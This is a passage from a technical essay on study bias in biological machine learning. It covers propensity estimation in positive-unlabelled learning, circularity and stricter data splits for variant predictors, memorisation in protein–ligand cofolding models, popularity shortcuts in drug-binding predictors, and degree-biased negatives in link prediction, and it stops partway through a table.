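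The difficulty is finding *e*, because the labels depend only on the product of the propensity and the true rate. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) explains that a model that doubles one and halves the other therefore fits the data equally well. Swapping the two also makes no difference. The 2% recorded rate among obscure genes could come from a true rate of 20% and a propensity of 10%, from 10% and 20%, or from 2% and 100%. More data of the same kind will not show which is right.

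Bekker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the propensity depends on fewer features than the true label does. For genes, a builder might assume that the propensity depends only on the number of publications. It is then roughly constant among genes with similar counts, so the builder can estimate it separately for each such group. Each group still needs a further assumption, such as that it contains some kind of gene that is always positive. For example, if all genes with few publications and a certain sequence pattern have the function, and 10% of them have records, the propensity for genes with few publications is 0.1.

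Bekker and colleagues alternate between fitting the propensity and fitting the classifier. They tested this on eight datasets to which they had added artificial features that controlled the labelling, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method ranked significantly better than two methods with a constant propensity and better than treating unlabelled cases as negative. Treating them as negative sometimes beat the constant-propensity methods, which can predict the right number of positives but pick the wrong cases. The test favoured the new method somewhat, because the method was given the features that drove the labelling and the propensity varied at most fourfold, compared with ninefold in the gene example.

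When a propensity is small, errors in it greatly change the estimated number of positives. If the builder sets the obscure genes' propensity at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the 18 records stand for 90 positives, and at 0.05 they stand for 360. Some errors are easy to catch because they imply an impossible total. A propensity of 0.3 for the famous genes, for example, would imply 120 positives among 100 genes. But for the obscure genes, where the builder most needs this check, it rules out only values below 0.02.

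*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test of whether a constant propensity can be assumed. The test treats the number of true positives as known and adds the unlabelled cases that a simple model ranks highest to the recorded positives until the set reaches that number. It then repeatedly assigns artificial labels within this set at a constant rate. It rejects a constant propensity if the features of the recorded positives differ from those of the whole set more than the features of the artificially labelled cases usually do.

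The test is worth running because the flexible methods are slower and can be less accurate when the propensity is constant. Teisseyre and colleagues compared one method of each kind on data with a constant propensity of 0.5. The constant-propensity method was more accurate on four of seven datasets, less accurate on two and tied on one, and it was about 3 to 14 times faster. Under strong study bias, however, the test may miss the problem, because a model trained on the records will rank famous negatives above obscure positives, and the filled-up set will then resemble the recorded positives too closely.

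Researchers have recently tried to replace assumptions about *e* with extra information. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, give the example of security blocklists, which tend to contain widely known kinds of malicious activity. For every recorded positive, their method needs a confidence, which is the probability that a case with those features is positive. Dividing the probability that such a case is recorded by this confidence gives the propensity. The confidences can be systematically too high or too low, as long as their order is right.

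In experiments with simulated labelling bias, the method's gain over treating unlabelled cases as negative varied widely. Average AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.667 on a set of house-number images, but the two approaches scored almost the same on diabetes data (0.734 and 0.736). The method gained little or nothing over the best competing method on each dataset. Most of these experiments took the confidences from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled cases, while the method had only 25 to 100 recorded positives. Someone working with data affected by study bias rarely has such a classifier. A curator's confidence in a record cannot replace it, because a curator can be certain that a well-documented gene is positive even when most genes with similar features are not.

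A smaller problem is that some methods require the pool of unlabelled cases to be a random sample of the whole population, and it no longer is one if the builder has moved the recorded positives into a separate list. In the example, this lowers the positive rate in the pool from 22% to 17.5%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) recommends putting the recorded positives back in the pool when computing the loss on unlabelled data, which removes this bias.

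### Testing a random sample of unlabelled cases

Testing a random sample provides the information that the records lack. Suppose the builder draws a random 100 of the 882 unlabelled obscure genes, has a laboratory test them, and finds 18 positives. That implies about 159 positives among the 882, or 177 including those already recorded, and a propensity of about 0.10. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 110 to 240 positives and 0.07 to 0.16 for the propensity, but they exclude most of the values that the records alone would allow. The builder can use this estimate in training and set aside some of the tested genes to measure precision.

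The sample must be random, and the test must find the positives in it. Both conditions can fail for the same reasons that the genes are little studied. If the laboratory drops genes for which it has no antibody, the rest are no longer a random sample, so the builder should report how many of the 100 genes the laboratory could not test. To check the test, the builder can mix in known positives without telling the laboratory which they are. If the laboratory detects only 80% of them, it has probably missed positives in the sample too.

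*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a learner chooses which cases an expert examines. The expert detects each positive with a fixed probability, so a case may be positive even if the expert does not detect it. The fixed probability is again a simplification, because an assay developed on famous proteins may work less well on obscure ones. Since most known positives are famous, testing the assay on them would then overestimate its sensitivity.

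Makrodimitris and colleagues doubt that anyone could persuade experimentalists to test random proteins for random functions. They add that reliable negatives may be impossible to get, because a protein may have a function only under certain conditions. That objection is hard to answer for the whole Gene Ontology, but a random sample is more realistic for a single function with a standard assay, or where checking a case means reading its records, as with the 4,906 proteins that Elkan and Noto used. Even then, the dataset should record a negative result as "not detected", along with the test conditions, and keep it separate from "never tested".

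## Splitting the data so that the test contains new cases

The test set is usually a random share of the labelled examples, often a fifth. When a few genes account for most of the dataset, they also account for most of the test set, so the score mainly measures how well the model does on new examples of genes it was trained on.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 genetic variants, half of which cause disease. It has 91 variants from each of 100 well-studied genes and one variant from each of 900 obscure genes. A test set made from a random fifth of the data would contain about 1,820 variants from well-studied genes and 180 from obscure ones. Each well-studied gene would still have about 73 variants in the training data, while the 180 obscure genes would have none. So about 91% of the test variants would come from genes that also appear in the training data.

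Suppose also that in each famous gene, 90% of the variants have the same label. A rule that ignores the variant and repeats the gene's most common training label gets 90% of the famous test variants right. If it guesses on the rest, it scores

0.91 × 90% + 0.09 × 50% = 86.4%.

On genes absent from the training data, the same rule would score 50%.

### Circularity in variant predictors

Real tools that predict whether a missense variant, which replaces one building block of a protein with another, causes disease have had a similar problem. Circularity is the inflation of test scores by overlap between training and test data. It is type 1 when the same variant is in both, and type 2 when the variants differ but come from the same gene. Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants*, demonstrated both types by testing ten tools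 on five datasets. They warned that a comparison that ignores circularity may rank a tool that benefits from it as the most accurate.

Type 1 is easy to remove if the tester knows which variants each tool was trained on. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* compared seven predictors with and without the overlap. All seven scored notably higher with the overlap, and their ranking changed. But developers don't always disclose their training data. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes an attempt to remove the training variants of ten leading tools from a test set. Two of the tools, REVEL and FatHMM, were trained on disease-causing variants from a database whose licence prevented their disclosure. For some other tools, the researchers had to reconstruct the training sets from published descriptions and could not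 guarantee that they matched the originals.

Type 2 circularity remains even after every variant shared by the training and test data is removed. The weighted version of FatHMM, for example, adjusts a variant's score by how often databases record harmful and harmless variants in related proteins. In the comparison by Grimm and colleagues, it performed best on some datasets but much worse on another.

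A test for this kind of dependence compares "mixed" genes, which have both harmful and harmless variants on record, with "pure" genes, whose recorded variants all have the same label. Knowing the gene is enough to know the label when the gene is pure, but doesn't help when the gene has equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants. A predictor that relies on the gene should therefore do much better on pure genes than on mixed ones.

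VariBench's *Variation datasets affecting protein tolerance* offers filtered versions of the five datasets for download, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Lin, Wells and colleagues (2024) used two of these filtered datasets to compare their predictor, VariPred, with older ones in *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred*. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and negative for predictions worse than chance.

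| Predictor | Pure genes | Mixed genes |
|---|---|---|
| FatHMM | 0.327 | 0.183 or 0.071 |
| MetaLR | 0.221 | 0.187 |
| VariPred | −0.145 | 0.466 |

Lin and colleagues give two different figures for FatHMM on mixed genes, both well below its score on pure genes, where it came first. MetaLR, which combines the scores of ten other tools, performs only slightly differently on pure and mixed genes.

The last row doesn't seem to justify Lin and colleagues' conclusion that VariPred is free of type 2 circularity. A predictor that ignored gene labels should do about equally well on both sets, but VariPred does worse than chance on one of them. The two sets also come from different databases, so the labels or the kinds of variants may differ for reasons unrelated to circularity. A sounder test would take pure and mixed genes from the same database.

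Even then, a better score on pure genes needs careful interpretation. Some genes tolerate almost no changes, and a model that has learned this is using real biology. Other genes are pure only because few people have studied them. A gene with a single recorded variant is always pure, so the pure group will tend to include many little-studied genes.

In the same study, Lin and colleagues ran another check that did not involve comparing databases. They made a version of their main test in which every gene had equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants, so a rule that gives every variant in a gene the same label would get exactly half of them right. VariPred's AUROC fell from 0.93 on the main test to 0.88 on this version, and its MCC fell from 0.71 to 0.62. So the predictor distinguishes variants within genes fairly well, but its original score partly reflected differences between genes.

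Predictors that combine other predictors can be circular through their components' training data. REVEL, for instance, uses 13 existing tools as inputs, so a test variant may be absent from REVEL's own training data but present in that of one of the 13. A developer who wants a clean test has to remove the variants that any component was trained on. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, reviewed 174 variant predictors and found that 31 of them use scores from tools trained on disease labels after 2014. They consider such scores riskier than older ones because the newer tools and today's benchmarks draw on the same clinical databases.

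### Choosing a split

The table lists five ways to divide a dataset, roughly from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Split | Cases in the test | What the score estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of examples | Accuracy on more examples of the same genes | Very little |
| By time | Examples recorded after a cut-off date | Accuracy on what people record next | Training loses the newest data |
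| By gene or project | All examples of some genes | Accuracy on new genes like those in the dataset | Fewer independent test cases |
| By similarity cluster | All members of some gene families | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of genes | Large families are hard to divide evenly |
| By attention decile | Genes from the least-studied groups | Accuracy on little-studied genes | Very few labels |

A random split can be the right choice. Lin and colleagues note that much of the literature allows the same gene in both the training and test sets, on the grounds that a useful clinical tool should exploit what doctors already know about a gene. If a hospital will only use the tool on 50 well-known genes, new variants in those genes are the cases the test should contain. The resulting score would be misleading if someone quoted it for the whole genome.

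A grouped split puts all examples of a gene in either the training set or the test set. For software, the group would be a project together with its copies, since a copy may share nearly all its code with the original. In the invented dataset, holding out a random fifth of the genes gives a test set of 20 famous genes with 1,820 variants and 180 obscure genes with 180 variants. The label-repeating rule now scores 50%, as it should. But famous genes still supply 91% of the test variants, as in the random split. Although none of the test genes appear in the training data, the score is still a poor measure of performance on obscure genes. Averaging the score within each gene and then across genes reduces the famous genes' weight to 10%.

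Grouping also shows how little independent evidence the test contains. A model that misjudges one variant in a gene tends to misjudge others there too. If errors on two variants of the same gene have a correlation of ρ, then *n* variants spread evenly over genes with *m* variants each are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,820 famous variants are worth 1,820 / (1 + 90 × 0.1) = 182. The margin of error is about three times as wide as the raw count suggests. The developer can recover some precision by holding out each fifth of the genes in turn, so that every gene serves as a test case once.

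Different genes may be close relatives with nearly the same sequence. A split by similarity cluster therefore groups genes whose proteins resemble one another and puts each group entirely in either the training or the test data. Bulloni and colleagues describe this approach as the gold standard for testing models in biology, and give the example of grouping all sequences that are more than 50% similar. The threshold is a compromise, because a loose definition of similarity can pull much of the dataset into one group. If protein A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may have to stay together even when A and C have little in common.

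Sequence may also be the wrong thing to compare. Two proteins with less than 40% of their sequence in common can have the same pocket and hold similar molecules in the same way, so a model that predicts how a drug molecule sits in a protein could copy its answer from one to the other. The developer should measure similarity by whatever a model could copy between cases.

None of these splits directly tests how well a model trained on famous genes works on obscure ones. To test that, the developer can rank genes by an attention measure, train on the most-studied deciles and test on the least-studied ones. The result may somewhat underestimate the final model's performance, because that model can also learn from the obscure genes held out for testing. The larger problem is the lack of labels. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 41 genes with experimental annotations but no linked papers, and an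 accuracy of 80% measured on them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Those genes may also be unusual, since somebody had a reason to test them.

An obscure gene can be nearly identical to a well-studied one, so splitting the data by how much each gene has been studied can still leave easy cases in the test set. Holding out whole clusters of similar genes, and reporting results separately for well-studied and little-studied genes, addresses both this similarity and the bias toward well-studied genes if the dataset is large enough.

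Splitting the data in these ways doesn't remove biases that occur across all genes. In ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their clinical significance, only 3.6% of disease-causing missense variants lie in the disordered parts of proteins, which have no stable shape, compared with 39.8% of harmless ones. Bulloni and colleagues warn that predictors trained on such data will do poorly on the roughly 1,550 disease-causing variants known in disordered regions. Splitting by gene leaves the same imbalance in the training and test sets, so an average score won't reveal this weakness.

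### Why a split by time is not enough

In a time split, the developer trains a model on everything recorded before a date and tests it on what came later. This is appealing because it imitates how people use a model. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* used a time split to check for type 1 circularity. REVEL's training data included ClinVar variants available until October 2015, so the researchers tested it and other tools on variants released between then and December 2016, and on a newer set that ran to March 2017.

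Those variants were new, but many of their genes may already have been in the data. The rank correlation between past and later attention to human proteins is 0.94, which suggests that people mostly add records to cases they already study. In the invented dataset, if next year's variants are spread across genes in the same proportions as this year's, 91% of the new test set will again come from the 100 famous genes. A time split therefore leaves most type 2 circularity in place.

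The effect can be strong in protein structures. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled structures of proteins bound to small molecules, or ligands, all released after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. They scored each from 0 to 100 for similarity to the closest training structure. Three quarters of the ligands scored above 50, as did 87% of those in PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark of such structures.

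The date a label was added to a database can be misleading, because databases often add labels years after the research behind them. A label added in 2024 may rest on a paper from 2020. A model trained on that paper, as a language model may have been, could output the answer despite a 2022 cut-off. The developer should split by the date of the earliest public evidence, using the database date only when that date is unknown.

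### Blind challenges

In a blind challenge, the organisers hide the answers until participants have submitted their predictions. The best-known in biology is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers obtain proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not released. Participants predict the structures from the sequences, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, credit CASP with showing which methods made real progress, including AlphaFold2, which transformed the field.

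This design rules out direct copying of the answers, even by a model whose training data nobody can inspect. That matters more now that many tools build on large pre-trained models with undisclosed data. The design also limits tuning to the test, provided that participants cannot submit repeatedly and keep their best score. Schwartz and colleagues compare this to running many statistical tests and reporting only the one that succeeded by chance. DREAM, another series of challenges, limits the number of submissions for this reason.

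However, the organisers can only use cases that somebody has chosen to solve. Before a large American programme began to push for novelty in 2000, over 70% of newly determined protein structures were at least 95% similar in sequence to earlier ones, so a blind test drawn from them would have consisted largely of near repeats. Proteins that nobody can crystallise, or that nobody wants to, don't enter such a challenge. Schwartz and colleagues mention insect odour receptors, a family with few known structures, for which AI models are not yet biologically accurate.

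Some recent challenges were also too small to support firm conclusions. CASP16 included unreleased protein–ligand structures from pharmaceutical companies, so it depended less on the interests of public research. But Škrinjar and colleagues say that it had few targets, that very similar structures were already public, and that most of the deep learning methods did not take part.

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation is a challenge that tests variant predictors. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* describes its sixth round. To reduce overlap with training data, the assessors excluded any variant for which ClinVar or either of two other major databases had information on disease before the challenge closed. They acknowledge that some of the remaining variants may have appeared earlier in papers or specialised databases.

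The assessors also describe a form of circularity that hiding the answers does not prevent. Clinical laboratories may consult prediction tools when they decide whether a variant causes disease. Older guidelines treated a tool's output as supporting evidence only, while newer recommendations give some tools more weight. If laboratories used a tool to label the test variants, its agreement with those labels will overstate its accuracy. The assessors think this may have affected the most recently classified variants. A tester could reduce the problem by using only labels that rest on other evidence, such as family studies, but the dataset would be smaller.

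### Variant predictors on unfamiliar proteins

Strict splits lower the scores of recent variant predictors, but not drastically. Lin and colleagues retrained VariPred so that no test protein shared more than 30% of its sequence with a training protein. The MCC fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while the AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The model still ranked variants well, but its yes-or-no decisions became less reliable, possibly because the cut-off between harmful and harmless suited the familiar proteins better.

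The best method in the study that used no disease labels scored an MCC of 0.60 on the original test. Training on labels appeared to add 0.15 on that test, but only about 0.05 on unfamiliar proteins. The second figure is rough, because the 0.60 comes from a different set of test proteins. The split also applied only to the labelled variants. VariPred builds on a protein language model trained on tens of millions of unlabelled sequences, which probably included many of the test proteins or their relatives. This is harmless for most uses, because the sequences of obscure proteins are public too, but it means the test did not measure how VariPred handles proteins unlike anything in the language model's data.

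Scoring each protein separately is another way to avoid type 2 circularity. For each protein, Livesey and Marsh (2025) correlate a tool's scores with measurements from deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method that tests many variants of one protein. Information about how often a gene is linked to disease cannot help a tool rank the variants within that gene. However, the laboratory test may measure a function unrelated to the disease.

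Bulloni and colleagues report that, across benchmarks of this kind, tools that learn from sequences and evolution without clinical labels consistently rank near the top. This supports the view that circularity had inflated the scores of some label-trained tools. However, VariPred's remaining advantage suggests that labels are still useful.

### Structure predictors and the distance from their training data

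When retraining a model is impractical, testers can instead sort the test cases by their similarity to its training data. Škrinjar and colleagues did this for cofolding models, which take a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical formula and predict the shape of the two together. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, covers 2,600 protein–ligand systems. They tested four models with similar designs: AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

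The similarity score multiplies how much of the binding pocket the test structure shares with a training structure by how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features when they sit in the pocket. A high score therefore requires a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket. A prediction counted as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atoms was at most 2 ångströms and the prediction closely reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein.

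All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions from their training data. The decline alone would not prove this, because unfamiliar cases might be harder. To check, they ran a conventional docking program with physics-based scoring and gave it the correct protein shape and pocket. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar cases do not seem to be physically harder. This control is worth copying wherever a method exists that did not learn from the same data.

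Another baseline copied the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and adjusted it slightly. On familiar cases, it came close to AlphaFold3, especially when only the ligand's position counted. The baseline had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the true answer to choose which structure to copy. Still, its results show that copying would be enough to achieve much of the success on familiar cases.

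Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, had over 25,000 additional database entries of the usual kind to train on. The extra data made more of the test cases similar to training examples, but success at a given level of similarity did not noticeably improve. The comparison used only structures released after Boltz-2's training cut-off in June 2023, so it included fewer unfamiliar cases.

The models struggled with new ligand positions in familiar pockets, so these results do not directly measure study bias among proteins. They usually found the right pocket, and even test cases with similarity scores of only 30 to 40 shared on average more than 60% of their protein sequence with the closest training case. Škrinjar and colleagues say explicitly that the trend is not a failure on lesser-studied proteins. Research attention may matter more for ligands. The models did better on ligands with more than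 100 close analogues in the training data, such as common cofactors, and these ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity.

Other evidence partly supports this. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* considers Runs N' Poses and PoseX, another large benchmark, and concludes that cofolding models beat classical docking in favourable cases but depend strongly on similarity to their training data.

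*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports a more encouraging result, that co-folding models can accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 92% to 94% of cases, compared with 83% for a docking program. This criterion is looser than the one in Runs N' Poses, because a ligand can meet it while facing the wrong way. All the complexes involve a single protein, Mac1, so the result is encouraging for chemists who want to try new molecules on a known target, but it doesn't show how well the models work on unfamiliar proteins.

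A model that scores poorly on a strict test can still be useful in practice. A later version of the Mac1 study, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, describes earlier work in which AlphaFold2's protein models looked worse than experimental structures when researchers used them to reproduce known ligand positions. When researchers then searched for new ligands with each type of structure, the two searches produced similar numbers of ligands, and the ligands were of similar quality.

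## Checking whether a model predicts from popularity

A model that scores worse on unfamiliar proteins may have learned real biology that transferred poorly, or it may have learned little more than which proteins usually get a positive label. The data split alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

An invented dataset contains laboratory tests of whether drugs bind to two proteins. Protein A has 90 binding and 10 non-binding records, and protein B has 5 and 45. A majority rule that ignores the drug and predicts each protein's most common label, like the label-repeating rule for gene variants, is right for 90 + 45 = 135 of the 150 records, or 90%. If the rule ranks all of A's records above all of B's, its AUROC is 0.88. But it can't distinguish which of two drugs is more likely to bind to A, and it has no basis for a prediction about a third protein.

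An attention-only baseline predicts only from the number of records for each case and their labels, without using the case's features. A model trained on protein sequences can learn the same rule, because a sequence identifies a protein as well as a name does.

### AI-Bind and DeepPurpose

Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2021), in *AI-Bind*, found this shortcut in DeepPurpose, a library of deep learning models that use a ligand's chemical formula and a protein's sequence to predict whether the two bind. The figures here are from the 2021 preprint, and the main AUROCs in the 2023 journal version differ by 0.01 or less.

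The data came from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements, and covered 1,391 proteins and 10,416 ligands. A pair counted as binding if its dissociation constant, which is lower for tighter binding, was under 30 nanomolar. Only 16% of the records met that threshold. For each protein and each ligand, Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the degree ratio

*ρ* = *k*⁺ / (*k*⁺ + *k*⁻),

where *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are the numbers of binding and non-binding records in the training data. Proteins A and B have ratios of 0.9 and 0.1. In the real data, 92% of ligands and 52% of proteins had only one kind of record, so their ratio was exactly 0 or 1.

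Proteins and ligands with more records tended to bind more tightly. The rank correlation between record count and dissociation constant was −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for ligands. Chatterjee and colleagues built artificial networks to test when this relation creates a shortcut. Without the relation, a predictor that used only record counts could not separate binding pairs from the rest. With the relation and realistic noise, it did well if a few proteins had a very large number of records, as in BindingDB, and worse if none did.

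The baseline for the real data uses the binding and non-binding records of a protein and a ligand to estimate the chance that they bind. If the protein is new, the estimate is the ligand's degree ratio. If both are new, every pair gets the same estimate, so the AUROC has to be 0.50.

| Test pairs | Baseline AUROC | DeepPurpose AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Main cross-validation | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Protein and ligand both in training data | 0.83 | 0.82 |
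| New protein, known ligand | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| New protein and new ligand | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Holding out only the proteins would not have exposed the problem, because the baseline could still predict from the ligands' records. The baseline fails only when both the proteins and the ligands are new.

The researchers also shuffled the sequences among the proteins and the chemical formulas among the ligands, so each protein kept its own records but had another protein's sequence. DeepPurpose's AUROC stayed at 0.85. On the original data, its predictions for proteins had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the proteins' degree ratios.

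DeepPurpose had a slightly larger area under the precision–recall curve than the baseline (0.65 against 0.61), and its score of 0.60 (±0.066) on new pairs suggests that it had learned a little chemistry. MolTrans, a more elaborate model that represents molecules by their substructures, also did much worse on new pairs, scoring 0.952 on known proteins and ligands but only 0.575 when both were new.

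### Two remedies and a change of dataset

AI-Bind is also the name of the researchers' own set of models, which they trained with two remedies. The first adds negative examples for proteins and ligands that have too few. Chatterjee and colleagues connected all known binding pairs into a network and counted the steps from each protein to each ligand. In BindingDB, measured binding weakens with distance in this network, so they used pairs seven steps apart as non-binding examples. They then dropped every protein and ligand that still had only binding or only non-binding examples. Most of the added pairs are presumably untested, so their labels are guesses.

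The other remedy is pre-training on molecules without binding labels. AI-Bind's best model, VecNet, starts from numerical descriptions of molecules learned from 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins. A small neural network then learns from the binding data how to combine these descriptions. VecNet describes an unfamiliar protein using sequence patterns that also occur in proteins outside the binding data, so it depends less on having seen binding records for that protein.

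On the rebalanced data, with protein and ligand both new, VecNet had an AUROC of 0.745, DeepPurpose 0.642 and MolTrans 0.619. Chatterjee and colleagues claim a 24% improvement in AUROC over DeepPurpose, but that figure matches a comparison of VecNet's score on the rebalanced data with DeepPurpose's 0.60 on the old data. When both are scored on the rebalanced data, the improvement is 16%, and the claimed 74% gain in area under the precision–recall curve falls to 25%. This second measure is especially hard to compare across datasets because an uninformative predictor scores roughly the share of positives, which was about 0.30 in the old test and 0.47 in the rebalanced one.

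The new test may also be easier. The old dataset counted every pair weaker than 30 nanomolar as non-binding, including those just past the cutoff. The new one counts measured pairs as binding up to 1,000 nanomolar and as non-binding from 1,000,000 nanomolar, and leaves out those in between. Its other test negatives are pairs at least eleven steps apart. DeepPurpose's rise from 0.60 to 0.642 could therefore come from better training data, an easier test or chance. To distinguish between the first two, a developer could train one copy of the model on each dataset and test both on the same measured pairs.

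Docking simulations on proteins associated with COVID-19 provided a further check. Of 84 pairs that VecNet ranked near the top, 74 passed the binding threshold of −1.75 kcal/mol, where lower means tighter binding. That threshold was lenient, since the bottom-ranked pairs had a median of −3.0 and so at least half of them also passed. The gap between that median and the −7.65 for the top-ranked pairs is better evidence, although it comes from simulations.

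### Popularity in gene networks

A decade earlier, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, had found a similar effect in gene function prediction. Many methods in that field assume that a gene shares functions with its partners in a network. Gillis and Pavlidis instead ranked human genes once, roughly by how many Gene Ontology terms each had, and used that ranking as the prediction for every function. The mean AUROC was 0.90. They call this result circular because they built the ranking from the same annotations they tested it on, but it shows how well a single generic ranking can score.

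Real network data contain a weaker version of that ranking. When Gillis and Pavlidis ranked genes only by their number of partners in a protein interaction network, the mean AUROC was 0.63. GeneMANIA, an algorithm that had access to the whole network, scored 0.70. Partner counts alone therefore gave about two thirds of GeneMANIA's gain over chance. Both approaches also did well on largely the same functions (correlation 0.95).

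To test individual functions for guilt by association, Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of partners but got different ones. For one function, the real network's AUROC of 0.67 was clearly higher than the random networks' scores (p < 0.001). For another, the real network scored higher, at 0.78, but the evidence that its specific links mattered was weaker (p ≈ 0.035).

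Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether richly annotated genes have more functions or have only been studied more. In the 2012 opinion piece *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues say that predictions favouring such genes tend to be correct but generic. A biologist looking for genes involved in a particular process gains little from a list headed by TNF, which would be near the top for almost any process.

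A builder can also create the shortcut by sampling negatives at random. In link prediction, a model must tell hidden links in a network (the positives) from random unlinked pairs (the negatives). Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, point out that a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to turn up in a random sample of links as a node with one. In a random sample of unlinked pairs, the two turn up about equally often. Popular nodes are therefore more common among the positives than among the negatives.

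They scored each pair by multiplying its two nodes' numbers of links. Over 90 networks, this product averaged an AUROC of 0.83 and beat more than half of 26 methods. If the logarithm of the number of links follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and popular nodes don't preferentially link to one another, their formula for the expected AUROC simplifies to

AUROC = Φ(σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A σ of 1 gives 0.84 and a σ of 2 gives 0.98, so a very uneven network makes the test almost trivial.

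Aiyappa and colleagues corrected this bias by drawing the negatives from a list in which each node appears once for every link it has. The score for the product of the two nodes' degrees fell to 0.54, which put it last, while one graph neural network rose from 14th to 2nd. The corrected ranking also better matched how well the methods recommended new links from the whole network, so a developer who used the usual benchmark would probably have picked a worse method.

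The effect also appears outside biology. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), the AUROC of a score based only on link counts fell from 0.976 with random negatives to 0.550 with negatives matched on their numbers of links. Choosing "harder" negatives by network structure or by meaning did not lower the AUROC, which was at least 0.985.

### Running an attention-only baseline

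A developer can often build such a baseline in an afternoon. For a protein–drug pair, the inputs are the protein's and the drug's degree ratios and their numbers of records, which a simple logistic regression can combine. A protein with one binding record has a ratio of 1 on very little evidence, so it helps to pull small counts toward the overall positive rate *p*:

(*k*⁺ + *mp*) / (*k*⁺ + *k*⁻ + *m*).

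With *p* = 0.16 and *m* = 10, a single binding record gives 0.24 instead of 1. A version that uses only the counts, without their labels, is also worth running. If it does nearly as well, how much a protein has been studied predicts the label. If only the labelled version does well, some proteins in the dataset have lopsided labels, but not necessarily because they are well studied.

The baseline should use only training labels, because including test labels would make it look too strong. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of models that predict binding strength, used the average strength within each protein's family as its baseline. The baseline's correlation with the measured values was 0.56, but it would have been 0.67 if the average had included each test case's own label.

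If the baseline scores close to the model, the model's score is not evidence that it has learned how molecules bind. Similar scores don't prove that the model uses the same cue, since two predictors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. To find out, a developer could build a test on which the cue is useless, for example by taking 10 binding and 10 non-binding records for protein A and 5 of each for protein B from the invented dataset. The majority rule gets half of these 30 right. A model that does much better must be using something else, although that could still be the drugs' records rather than their chemistry.

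Popular cases may also actually be positive more often. Chemists may keep working on a protein because they have found many compounds that bind to it. Removing such differences would make the predicted probabilities less accurate for those proteins.

A model may still rely on popularity when a popularity baseline scores poorly on average, because the average can hide opposite effects. In one of Gillis and Pavlidis's networks, ordering genes by their number of partners gave a mean AUROC of 0.48. But their algorithm still did best on functions whose genes had unusually many or unusually few partners. The baseline therefore needs a separate score for each function or protein with enough records.

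### Shuffling the features

The result depends on how the developer shuffles the sequences. To repeat the DeepPurpose test, the developer gives each protein another protein's sequence, uses the same swaps in the training and test data, and retrains the model. Each protein still has a fixed sequence that identifies it, but it is the wrong sequence. If the score doesn't change, the model can do equally well on this test without correct sequences.

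Shuffling only the test data of an already trained model will lower its score if it has learned chemistry, but also if it has learned to recognise proteins by their sequences, because the swaps attach the wrong records to them. A drop in the score therefore doesn't show which of the two the model has learned. Giving each record its own random sequence, even when two records belong to the same protein, also removes the information that identifies the protein. A model retrained on such data with both inputs scrambled should score about 0.5, and a higher score would suggest a leak elsewhere.

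An unchanged score after retraining is a stronger criticism of the benchmark than of the original model. The original may have used some real chemistry, and the retrained model may have relied on memorised records only because it had nothing better to use. For DeepPurpose, the 0.94 correlation with the degree ratio and the poor score on new pairs tie the result to the original model.

A lower score after shuffling the sequences is also ambiguous. Related proteins have similar sequences, so a model with the correct sequences can apply one protein's records to its relatives. Shuffling prevents this, so the score may fall even if the model had learned only which families bind a lot. Swapping sequences only within families would keep most of the family information while removing what is specific to each protein.

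### Plotting errors against attention

A plot of the overall error rate can miss the shortcut entirely. The majority rule gets 10 of protein A's 100 records wrong and 5 of protein B's 50, so its error rate is 10% for both. Separating the two kinds of error shows the problem:

| Protein | Records | *ρ* | Non-binding pairs predicted to bind | Binding pairs predicted not to bind |
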